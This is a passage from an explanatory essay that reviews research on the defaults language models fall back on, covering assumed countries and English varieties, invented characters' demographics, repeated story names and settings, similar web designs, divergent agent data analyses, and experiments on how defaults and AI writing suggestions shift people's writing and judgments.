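| One user who wants an Indian setting | 0% | Wrong country in at least one answer out of three |

The population figures are my rough estimates and count England and Scotland only once, as part of the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom is the bigger anomaly, with under 2 percent of the population but 26.9 percent of the answers, about 17 times its share of the population.

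An even split of stories across countries is useful for detecting that a model favours some of them, but it would give Greece as many stories as India. A split by population seems fairer to the world as a whole. For requests in English, a split by number of native speakers is also a plausible comparison, although many people who write to models in English grew up with another language.

These averages don't help an individual user much. If a model picked settings in proportion to population, a user who wanted an Indian setting would get one about a third of the time, and a user who wanted a Greek one would get it about once in 400 attempts. To serve both, the model has to know something about the user or ask. Even if it knew the user's country, it would still be guessing what they want, since a novelist in Delhi may be happy with a story set in New York.

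### People whom the prompt leaves undescribed

The same problem of comparison arises with characters. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), researchers gave models only the answers to a personality test and asked them to invent the person who might have given them, repeating this for ten sample populations per model. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced more women, two Llama models produced more men, and GPT-4o made 29.27 percent of its people non-binary. That is close to an even three-way split, but far above the share in any national population. The right share depends on whom the invented people are supposed to represent, and GPT-4o's mix would be a serious error in a simulated opinion poll.

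There is evidently no single gender default across models and tasks. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) tested ChatGPT with four story prompts, each repeated ten times, which produced 40 responses for each way of describing the main character. When the prompt specified no gender, ChatGPT tended to use neutral names such as Alex. This was a small test of one product. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026) cites a different result from Finkley and others, in which models that gave a gender to animal characters disproportionately made them masculine when the prompt had left gender open.

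Age has received less attention. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* found that models do not necessarily use a broad range of adult ages when a story prompt leaves age open. A user who reads one story would have no reason to notice, because any single age is plausible.

*Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) examines whose point of view a model takes when nobody assigns it one. It compares five models' ordinary responses to social situations with responses written in the role of particular kinds of people. The ordinary responses were closest to those for able-bodied people in all five models and for middle-aged people in four. They were also closest to those for native-born and white people, but some models' responses were closer to those for men and others' to those for women. As with the metaphors, closeness may only mean that the description gave the model little to add.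 A model told to answer as a disabled person may mention the disability, while one told to answer as an able-bodied person may have no reason to mention being able-bodied.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing open models' labels for texts with labels from human annotators of different backgrounds. With no profile assigned, every instruction-tuned model agreed more with white annotators than with Black or Asian ones, and more with college-educated annotators than with less educated ones. The average gaps between men and women were below 0.01 on the agreement measure. This is better evidence of a default point of view, at least for labelling tasks, but it does not show what kinds of people the same models would put in a story.

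### American and British English

In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) asked ten models to answer questions in about 50 words. One set of questions was fairly formal and the other conversational, with about 300 questions in each, judging by the percentages. Their program classified each answer as American or British by comparing how often its short phrases appear in American and British books. It correctly classified 93 percent of news passages whose origin was known.

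When the prompt asked only for "English", the classifier labeled 66 to 79 percent of the answers as American. Requesting British English lowered the range to between 30 and 70 percent, with GPT-4o falling from 79 to 45 percent on the formal questions. Three small models, including a British one, changed least, which may partly reflect a limited ability to follow instructions. The classifier also has to choose one variety even when American and British writers would use the same words, so some of the GPT-4o answers it still labeled American may contain no American spellings.

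The original answers show a strong American default compared with an even split between the two varieties, but almost none compared with the training text. The same program rated 72 to 80 percent of the text in six public training collections as American, so the models may simply reproduce the mix they learned from. That would not make the default any more suitable for a user in London, for whom the appropriate share of American English is close to zero.

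The ten models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are at least a year and a half old, so the exact shares may be different for newer models.

### What real users reveal

These tests deliberately remove clues that real users supply. Nayeem and Rafiei dropped every question that contained a distinctively American or British word, so their figures do not cover cases where a user types "colour" and gets an answer in British English. Users also mention cities, shops and prices, and some products give the model an approximate location.

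The most common clue to the setting is the language of the request. To test how much it helps, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age. They put these to 32 models in 12 languages. In the 11 languages other than English, the models' responses contained the American answer 50 percent of the time on average. Coincidence would account for 26 percent, because some local answers match the American one. Indonesia, for example, has the same drinking age as the United States.

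The gap of 24 points overstates how often the language clue failed. A response counts if it contains the American answer anywhere, and the most common fault, in 17.5 percent of responses, was to add an American answer to the correct local one. A Korean who asks for their country's phone code and gets the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan has what they need. In 6.5 percent of responses, the American answer replaced the local one. One model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date of the US Constitution. In another 8.7 percent, the model gave an answer that is valid in the United States and in some of the countries where people speak the language. A Spanish speaker who gets 911 as the emergency number can use it in Mexico but should dial 112 in Spain.

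In this test, post-trained models listed more answers per question than their base versions, whereas post-training made answers less varied in most of the earlier tests. The extra answer was often the American one, and the increase in answers correlated with the increase in American ones (r = 0.95). The longer lists also spread answers more evenly among countries that share a language. Part of the measured American bias may come from the longer lists, because the 26 percent baseline assumes a single answer per question.

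Language is a weak clue to a user's country when many countries share it. In English, the models gave answers for the United States too often and answers for Australia, New Zealand and South Africa too rarely. Countries with more speakers were generally better represented, but the effect was gradual. Ten times as many speakers raised a country's representation score by about 0.19, where 1 is its proper share.

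Some assistants also keep a stored memory of earlier conversations, which could supply the user's country. None of these studies tested such a memory. It might remove much of the American default for a user in Nairobi, but the results of Miao and colleagues suggest that a model can have the user's location and still choose the wrong units. A memory can also be wrong or out of date. When Arif and colleagues named the country in the prompt but added a false statement about its customs, only 16 to 18 percent of Llama's and Gemma's free answers followed the real norm, compared with 40 to 44 percent when the prompt gave no information about the country. A mistaken note in memory might have the same effect, and the user would be less likely to know it was there.

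## Style, page design and framing when the request leaves them open

Several versions of a story's style, a web page's look or an analysis's angle may be equally good, and a user has no fact to check them against, as they would when checking an emergency phone number against the country they live in. Such requests are common. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort about 35,000 short English messages that people had sent to a chatbot, and GPT-4o classed three quarters of them as having more than one valid answer. The sample excluded messages longer than 200 characters, which may specify more.

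### How alike the answers are

Jiang and colleagues chose 100 of these open requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model they tested, with detailed results for 25 models. They compared the answers using an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of two answers with vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

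sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Identical answers have a similarity score of 1, and answers to unrelated requests mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with average scores of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

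A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret, because two answers to the same request share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ. For example, a metaphor that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief can score above 0.8. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) had a language model label the main idea of each answer in a sample of the original answers from 43 models, then compared only answers to the same request with different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70, and 20 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8. When the researchers grouped the answers by their vectors instead, 32 percent of pairs from different groups scored above 0.8.

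Some convergence remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues report that 61.2 percent of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. That ratio is uncertain because the chart behind the 61.2 percent appears to count requests by their average similarity, while the critique counts individual pairs. The two teams may also disagree less than the critique suggests. The October 2026 online text of *Artificial Hivemind* is milder than the passages quoted in the critique, and calls the unrelated answers "only a reference for the similarity scale".

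Jiang and colleagues plotted the models' metaphors about time and saw two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues got a clearer result by counting ideas. They collected 750 metaphors from 15 newer models and labelled what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent and a weaver in 13.6 percent, though some answers offered several metaphors. In the answers they had from the original study, the shares were 90.2 and 3.3 percent. Both counts show one dominant default, the river, where the plot suggested two. If two people each ask one of the newer models, chosen at random, both will get a river about 65 percent of the time (0.805 squared).

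Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics in the critique. Across all 12, the most common idea accounted for an average of 48 percent of the answers that the labelling model could classify. People's answers might not be much more varied, because comparing time to a river is an ancient habit. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to write metaphors so they could check, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

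### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, used five variants of the prompt "Write a story" to collect 20,000 stories from four small models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. Some of the 11 are ordinary words, such as "baker" and "mayor", but these contribute little to the total. Just over half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56 percent of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

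The name "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words in these stories and 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021. Rates in amateur Reddit stories were similar to those in the novels, so the difference does not depend on comparing the stories with professional writing or book-length plots.

The models did not simply copy the most common stories in their training text either. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's public post-training data. Fewer than 4 percent contained any of the 11 words, although the share rose from 3.0 percent in fine-tuning to 8.0 percent in preference training and 10.9 percent in reinforcement learning. Many of the other stories are fan fiction or contain adult material. The researchers suspect that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sex, which would leave the lighthouse keeper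 as a safe choice, but they did not test this.

A simpler possible explanation is that post-training only strengthens an existing tendency. The default depends on how often lighthouses appear in responses to a request as bare as "Write a story", and most fan fiction presumably answers requests that already name the characters. Lighthouses could therefore be rare in the whole collection but still fairly common among the answers to open requests.

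Models reuse plots as well as names. *Echoes in AI* (2025) gave stories higher scores when their plot elements rarely reappeared in a model's alternative continuations of the same story. Human stories scored significantly higher than those by GPT-4 and Llama 3, and Llama 3's plot elements also appeared in GPT-4's continuations. Both models are now old. The score measures how far a story departs from what models would write, so it does not show how much human stories differ from one another.

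As with a character's age, a person who asks for only one story has no way to notice the repetition.

### Fonts, colours and layouts

*Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that websites could converge in the same way. Vibe coding means describing software in ordinary language and letting a model write the code. In the paper's main example, a request for a landing page for a Japanese retail chain produced a sparse page with a lot of white space, although Japanese web design tends to put much more information on a page. The models' output explained the sparse layout as a Japanese preference.

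That justification may do more harm than the layout, because a client who doesn't know the Japanese market may take it for expertise and look no further. Some Japanese companies do want a sparse page, and a client familiar with the market can ask for a denser one.

The paper is mostly argument. Shin and colleagues reviewed 63 sources, 50 of them blog posts, forum threads and similar material. One of the researchers spent a week trying six tools, and the team then worked out where known kinds of harm could arise. They counted how many sources described each step of the process, not how many generated sites share a layout. The review documents complaints about generic designs, and the trials show how easily a default can go unchallenged, since only Replit asked for more detail when a request was too short. But none of this shows how often generated pages look alike, or whether they are more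 alike than pages by human designers. The paper also notes that ready-made design frameworks such as Bootstrap had already made websites look similar.

In Amplifying's test, Claude Code chose shadcn/ui in 90 percent of the classified answers about interface components. Pages built from the same components are likely to look similar unless someone restyles them, but Amplifying did not examine the pages, so this is only indirect evidence about page design.

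*Improving frontend design through Skills*, a November 2025 guide from the model developer Anthropic, also acknowledges that a language model with no design guidance will almost always give a landing page the Inter font, purple gradients on a white background and little animation. Anthropic attributes this to training data in which safe designs dominate, but the guide doesn't test that explanation. The description is credible because Anthropic sees a great deal of its model's output, but the guide supports it with before-and-after pictures and no counts, and it also promotes a product feature.

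The guide's remedy is a prompt of about 400 tokens that tells Claude to avoid Inter and purple gradients, among other things. Claude then tends to settle on another font, Space Grotesk, so the prompt warns against that as well. Anthropic may have contributed to this habit, because a shorter prompt in the same guide recommends Space Grotesk.

Anthropic also offers its design guidance as an add-on. According to the product page, *Frontend Design*, the add-on switches on automatically when a user asks for an interface and favours unexpected font pairings and asymmetrical layouts. Users may well prefer the result, but it is still a default. A user who never mentioned fonts gets ones that reflect Anthropic's taste instead of what is common on the web.

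### Which analysis the user gets

A question about data can leave even more open than a request for a web page. Suppose a developer replaces the login page from the earlier example and asks an agent whether people now log in faster. On the old page, five users took 10 seconds each. On the new page, four took 8 seconds each and the fifth took 28.

| Way of comparing | Old page | New page | Conclusion |
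|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 seconds | 12 seconds | 20 percent slower |
| Median (the middle value) | 10 seconds | 8 seconds | 20 percent faster |
| Mean, leaving out the 28-second login | 10 seconds | 8 seconds | 20 percent faster |

The median is a sensible choice for someone who cares about the typical user, and the mean for someone who cares about the total time users spend. Leaving out the slowest login is reasonable if that user had walked away from the screen, but not if the new page confused them. More data would not show which method to use, because with 5,000 users in the same proportions, each method would give the same answer with a smaller margin of error.

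Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested how much such choices vary between AI agents. They gave each agent a dataset and a hypothesis, and the agent chose how to clean the data, which other factors to adjust for and which statistical method to use. The three datasets concerned whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI help makes programming tasks take longer, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. Four models carried out 4,946 analyses, and an auditing model rejected a third of them as invalid.

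On the question about television news, the estimated effects in the accepted analyses ranged from negative to positive. The agents differed in how many factors they adjusted for, whether they pooled survey years, which regression method they used and how they calculated the uncertainty. The uncertainty calculation cannot change the direction of an estimate, but it can change whether the agent reports that the data support the hypothesis.

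Human analysts disagree too. In an earlier project, 29 teams studied the referee data, and 20 found significant evidence of bias while nine did not. The variation among the agents is therefore not a sign that they were incompetent.

These results are almost the opposite of the lighthouse stories. The agents had no single dominant answer, so their defaults would look weak on a measure of concentration. Yet the choice of method, which the user did not make, has a large effect on the result. A user who asks once gets one analysis and cannot see that another run might have reversed the conclusion.

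In one respect, agents probably have more freedom in ordinary use than they had in the test. Bertran and colleagues told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate, so the agents could not choose, for example, between the mean and the median. A developer who asks whether people log in faster leaves that choice open.

In another respect, it may overstate the variation, because only a fifth of the planned conditions used a neutral prompt. The others told the agent that the hypothesis was implausible or plausible, or instructed it to look for support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest instructions to find support than under the sceptical prompts. But those instructions openly encouraged the agent to try analyses until one supported the hypothesis, and few users would ask for that. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible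 or implausible made a modest difference.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found a stronger effect of beliefs. Agents told to hold opposing prior beliefs often reported opposing conclusions from the same data, on questions in political science, public health, psychology and biology. The difference between the studies' results may come from how forcefully the instructions expressed those beliefs. If expectations matter this much, a developer who writes "I think the new page is faster" could bias the analysis without meaning to.

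The judgments of which analyses were "valid" may also be unreliable, because the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was one of the four analysts. It rejected 18 percent of its own analyses and between 26 and 48 percent of the other models' analyses. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, or it may have favored choices it would have made itself.

A list of an agent's main decisions would help a user judge the result, but it could omit the one that matters. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 items Bertran and colleagues recovered from the analyses were not on their prepared list of choices. In one example, a decision missing from that list changed the conclusion.

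### Whether such defaults are merely cosmetic

It is fair to treat some of these defaults as decoration. A user can see the font on a page, knows that other fonts exist and can change it in one line. Replacing the name Elias is nearly as easy. Replacing the lighthouse is harder because the plot may depend on it, but the user can at least see that the story has one.

A sparse layout limits how much a visitor reads before scrolling or leaving. The framing of an analysis has a larger effect because it can hide a fact the reader needs. If the agent reports only that the median login is 20 percent faster, the developer never learns that one user's login took 28 seconds, which would have made them question the result. Summaries and advice can also omit important facts. A lease summary that concentrates on the rent may leave out the clause that lets the landlord end the lease early, and a tenant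 who reads only the summary won't know about it.

A default is better judged by whether someone who sees only the result can tell what the alternatives were than by whether it concerns style or substance. Most people can tell this for a font, but almost no one who would ask an agent to choose a statistical method can tell what other methods it could have used.

Even visual defaults may matter, though they seem easy to change. Anthropic warns in its guide that generic design makes AI-generated interfaces easy to recognise and dismiss, which would harm a business. Shin and colleagues add that people without technical skills may accept the first version because changing it would take too much effort. Both claims are plausible, but the first rests on a company's judgement and the second largely on forum comments.

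Defaults are also useful because conventions help people, and a model that avoided every common choice would be tiring to use. Visitors find a menu quickly when it is where other sites put it, and readers immediately understand a familiar metaphor such as time as a river. An analyst who uses a field's standard method produces results that are easier to compare with earlier ones.

This supports having some convention more than it supports giving everyone the same one. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of many pairs of answers to open requests, and the judges often disagreed about which was better. The automatic scorers that developers use in training matched human ratings less well when people rated the answers about equally. As the first section showed, a small difference in reward between equally good answers can make one of them a strong default.

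### What asking for variety achieves

Several experiments have tested what happens when users ask for something different. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, such as asking the model to avoid what most language models would write. The strongest rewordings reduced the most common idea from 48 percent to 34 or 35 percent of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The share it could not classify roughly doubled. The effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Asking for originality evidently makes the usual answer less common, but it is less clear that it produces more ideas. The researchers did not check whether the metaphors were good.

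For names, the form of the request makes a large difference. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, researchers generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages. Their measure is the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name. If name i appears c_i times among N characters, that probability is

SR = Σ_i c_i(c_i − 1) / (N(N − 1))

| Method | Chance that two characters share a name | English-language characters with a real first name |
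|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 7.3% | 52% |
| List of the model's 20 commonest names to avoid | About 1.6% | 20% |
| Names chosen separately, with a record of earlier ones | 0.4% | 44% |

"Real" here means the name appears in US Social Security records. Simply telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not help, and names became slightly more repetitive in 13 of the 20 models.

A list of forbidden names removed more than three quarters of the repetition, but the researchers stress that it also moves repetition to new names. One of Google's Gemma models, for instance, used Hemlock 44 times. The list's bigger drawback is that most of the new names are invented, which would look odd in a story about an ordinary family.

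In the most effective method, the model writes the story with blanks for the names, then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each. A separate program picks a set, avoiding names that are common in the model's earlier stories. This uses about 3.3 times as many tokens. The blanks and proposals alone cut repetition by 89 percent, and keeping a record of earlier names raised the reduction to 95 percent.

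Individual readers may not value the improvement. Three people, one of them an author of the study, compared pairs of stories without knowing how each was produced, and showed no significant preference between the most effective method and ordinary requests. The test was small, but the result makes sense because someone reading two stories cannot notice that thousands of others contain the same name. A single user also cannot fully solve the problem through their own requests, because only someone with access to many users' stories can tell which names are overused.

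For data analysis, users can ask for several analyses instead of one. Bertran and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range of results along with the prompts that produced them. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) compared six models on a single task and dataset. It recommends using models from at least two companies, because the models prepared the data differently and could reach different conclusions. Both suggestions depend on the user suspecting that the method matters. The developer who reads that logins are 20 percent faster has little reason to ask for a second analysis, because the answer looks complete.

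## Experiments on whether defaults change what people write and decide

A developer who dislikes a purple web page can ask for a different one. Unlike prompt tests, experiments that randomly assign people to different defaults can show how often people do this. Psychologists and economists ran such experiments, often with forms and purchases, long before today's language models existed.

### When people keep a preselected option

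*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 results from 55 studies with 73,675 participants. In each study, some people had to opt in to an option, such as paying to offset carbon emissions, while others had it already selected and had to opt out. Preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no outcomes, the average difference was 27 percentage points.

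This is the gap between two opposite defaults. The gap between a default and no default can be much smaller. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an organ donation experiment in which 82 percent of people agreed to donate when that was the default and 42 percent when the default was not to donate. When people had to choose for themselves, 79 percent agreed. Jachimowicz and colleagues convert percentages to standard deviations with an arcsine transformation, whose usual form is

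d = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

The "yes" default had a large effect compared with the "no" default (82 versus 42 percent, d = 0.86, which is above their average) and almost none compared with asking (82 versus 79 percent, d = 0.08). The same could be true of a coding agent that supplies password login, so measuring the effect of that choice requires comparing the agent with one that supplies emailed links and with one that asks.

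The effects also varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significant in the opposite direction. About 98 percent of the variation comes from differences between the studies rather than sampling error, so someone who introduces a new default can't safely expect the average effect of 27 points.

Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations for why people keep a default. People may read it as advice from whoever designed the choice. They may treat it as what they already have, so that the alternatives look like losses. Or they may keep it because changing it takes effort. Two trained assistants rated how strongly each study's design involved each explanation. Defaults had larger effects in studies where they seemed more like advice and in studies where they seemed more like the status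 quo, although the second result weakened in a stricter analysis. The amount of effort a default saved made no measurable difference.

The result for ease probably doesn't carry over to language models. The researchers point out that the effort of opting out hardly varied across the studies, whereas it does vary across real policies. Chile, for example, replaced a tick box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement. The effort of changing a model's defaults varies at least as much, from changing a font to replacing a database.

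All of this evidence concerns whether a different default would have changed what people wrote or decided. It doesn't show whether they noticed the default or would have kept it after considering the alternatives. A model's default could also be stronger than one on a form, because a form shows the other option, even if only as an empty box, while a developer who receives a finished login page may see no alternative.

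### The dispute over publication bias

These averages could be too high if researchers and journals mostly publish experiments that worked. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and, if anything, found signs of the opposite. Using one method, they estimated that eight studies with large effects were missing, and adding them raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. They suggest that few people publish another demonstration of an effect that everyone expects. This explanation is plausible, but the method depends on unbiased results being symmetrical, and there is little reason to expect that when results vary this much.

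The dispute became sharper over nudges in general, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option available. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 400 effects and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and reduced the average to 0.04. Their title suggests that defaults don't work either, but their results by type of nudge do not support that:

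| Type of nudge | Original average | After correction | After correction, most precise result per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |

*How Well Do Nudges Work* explains that defaults belong to the "structure" type. Maier and colleagues call the evidence for that type undecided. When they use the most precise result from each study, the data favour an average effect over none by about three to one. The type also includes other techniques, and the reanalysis does not give a separate figure for defaults.

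Others object to averaging such different experiments at all. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn looked up the largest and smallest effects on food choices in the data. The largest, 3.08, came from a cafeteria where people ate more pasta when served bigger portions. The smallest, −0.24, came from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section. An average of the two would not help someone planning to change a menu. The three researchers also suspect that some studies of defaults are no longer run because the answer is already known.

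Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges the correction. Ninety-one percent of the published effects are positive. The correction assumes that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so with a centre near zero it implies many negative results that nobody published. If most nudges do little and a few do a lot, the published results would look much the same without those unpublished negative results. A different method, applied only to the positive results, gives an average of 0.37, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.60. This is good evidence that some nudges work, but it is too high as a forecast for a new nudge, because nobody knows beforehand whether the result will be positive.

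The evidence is weaker for some kinds of decision than for others. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger default effects in consumer choices and smaller ones in environmental choices. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reaches the conclusion in its title after a similar correction, although it covers much more than defaults. It is reasonable to conclude that defaults often change decisions and that the average effect may be smaller than 27 points. Measuring the effect of a particular default requires testing that default.

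### Writing with an ordinary model's suggestions

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, ran such a test with a language model. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had spent their whole lives in that country. Each person wrote four short texts in English: three about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. 24 Indians and 29 Americans were randomly assigned to write without help. The other 36 Indians and 29 Americans saw suggestions from GPT-4o, which offered up to ten words in grey whenever they paused. They could press tab to accept the words or keep typing.

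The researchers did not instruct GPT-4o to favour any culture. In a preliminary check, adding "Give American suggestions" to its instructions made little difference because it already defaulted to Western suggestions. The experiment therefore tested a default that ordinary users could encounter. In the Indian participants' sessions, the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, the first festival was always Christmas, and the first public figure was Western, with one exception.

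This very strong default had little visible effect on what the Indian participants chose to write about:

| Subject of the text | Without suggestions (24 people) | With suggestions (36 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 3 (8 percent) |
| Christmas | 3 (12.5 percent) | 5 (13.9 percent) |
| An Indian public figure | 13 (54 percent) | 16 (44 percent) |

Christmas gained only 1.4 percentage points, although the model proposed it first every time. Even if suggestions had no effect on the choice of sushi, all three sushi essays would come from the larger group about one time in five. The drop in Indian public figures is bigger but could also be chance. However, the groups are too small to rule out a sizeable effect. For Christmas, the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 16 points to a rise of about 19.

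The suggestions had a clearer effect on how people phrased their essays than on which festival they named as their favourite. People know their favourite festival, so they have a reason to ignore a wrong suggestion, but they are less likely to have a firm view on how to phrase the next clause. Participants accepted only 12 percent of the suggestions they saw, yet accepted text made up 53 percent of the average Indian essay and 42 percent of the average American one.

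Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect on style by converting the essays into vectors and comparing them with the cosine measure described in the previous section. The average similarity between an Indian essay and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, because grammatical errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

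The direction of this result is more convincing than its reported certainty, because the statistical test treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent. The essays come from only 118 people, and each appears in about 30 pairs, so one unusual writer could affect dozens of comparisons.

In a second test, which did not use pairs, the researchers trained a program to tell from an essay's vector whether an Indian or an American had written it. The program was right for 90.6 percent of the essays written without suggestions and 83.5 percent of those written with them. On the leave emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60.0 percent. Always answering "Indian" would have been right for 55 percent of the assisted emails, so the program could barely tell the two groups apart.

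It is less clear that the Indian participants came to write like Americans. Emails asking for leave are formulaic, and the model's most common suggestions included "finds you well" and "request a two-week", which are standard office English almost everywhere. The suggestions also made the Americans' essays more like one another, so both groups may instead have moved towards GPT-4o's usual style.

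To test which way the suggestions shifted writing style, Agarwal and colleagues compared each country's assisted essays with the other's unassisted essays. With suggestions, Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations towards the Americans' unassisted style, and Americans' writing moved 0.12 towards the Indians'. This is consistent with the model defaulting to a Western style, but the Indians also used more of the model's text, which could account for part of the difference.

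The researchers also read essays on the same subjects and found less cultural detail in the assisted ones. One participant who wrote about Diwali without assistance described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and honouring cows. An assisted essay focused on family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". These are illustrations, and they don't always fit the paper's account. The paper lists firecrackers among the details missing from the assisted essays, but its example of an assisted Diwali essay mentions fireworks as well as the traditional lamps.

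This experiment shows how a model's suggestions changed what people wrote, but it compares a Western-leaning model with no model, so its results combine the effect of having suggestions with the effect of those suggestions being Western. A third group with Indian-leaning suggestions would have separated the two effects.

Participants saw each suggestion and pressed a key to accept it, but Agarwal and colleagues did not report whether anyone noticed a change in their own style. The experiment also did not measure whether participants endorsed the suggestions they accepted. Indians edited or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5 percent of texts and Americans in 59.4 percent. Agarwal and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the suggestions suited Indians less well. They report it as highly significant, but they got that result by treating 100 random resamples of the same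 texts as new observations. Judging by how much those resamples vary, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Other experiments, which did not compare cultures, have found a similar loss of variety. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) cites three studies in which AI help could improve one person's work while making different people's work more alike. Each writer may still be right to accept the help, because the loss appears only across many people's work, as with the repeated name Elias.

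### Slants planted on purpose

Some experiments use a model that favours one side of an issue. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Jakesch and others in which people wrote with such a model and their own reported views moved towards that side. This is a larger claim than that the model changed their wording.

Such an experiment shows that influence is possible, but not how much influence an ordinary assistant has, because that also depends on how slanted the assistant is. Suppose an assistant whose suggestions all favour one side moves people's views by 10 points on some scale. An ordinary assistant that favours that side in 55 percent of its suggestions and the other side in 45 percent has a tenth of the net slant, so it would move views by one point if influence rises in proportion to slant.

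The effect of an assistant's ordinary slant could be smaller or larger than the effect of one planted for an experiment. People may recognise and discount a constant slant but miss a mild one. An experiment also lasts minutes, while someone may use the same assistant every day for years. To estimate the ordinary effect, researchers would have to measure the ordinary slant with a prompt test and then expose people to a slant of that size.

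### Summaries shown before or after the evidence

A summary has a default too, since it has to put some points first and leave others out. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, studied how much these choices matter when people can also read the underlying material. They asked 278 Americans to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first saw each product's Amazon description. Half then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four of the reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. At each stage they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it on five-point scales.

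The researchers again introduced the slant deliberately, rewriting Amazon's real summaries by hand so that the same camera had fast autofocus in one version and slow autofocus in the other. The reviews were real, but each participant saw either four good ones or four bad ones for a given product. Across the four products, each participant saw all four combinations of a good or bad summary with good or bad reviews.

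People's ratings moved towards the summary by an average of 0.64 points. The coefficients in the paper give the following shifts for someone whose earlier rating was average:

| Position of the summary | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 0.30 points up | 1.48 points down |
| After the reviews | 0.16 points up | 0.62 points down |

A negative summary placed before the reviews lowered the rating by about a point and a half out of a possible four. The same summary placed after the reviews had less than half that effect. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the summary and reviews disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

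Part of the gap between the effects of positive and negative summaries may come from the limits of the rating scale. If the product description left people fairly favourable, their ratings had more room to fall than to rise. The statistical model adjusts for the earlier rating in the same way for both kinds of summary, so it can't remove this effect. People kept their previous rating after 46 to 60 percent of the summaries, depending on the measure and on whether the two sources agreed.

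The order of information is also a default, set by the platform. Amazon and Google commonly put the AI summary above the material it summarises, where it had the most influence in this experiment. The reviews corrected a misleading summary in the experiment because participants had to look at them. On a real page, people can stop after the summary, and Wang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that searchers who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on further links.

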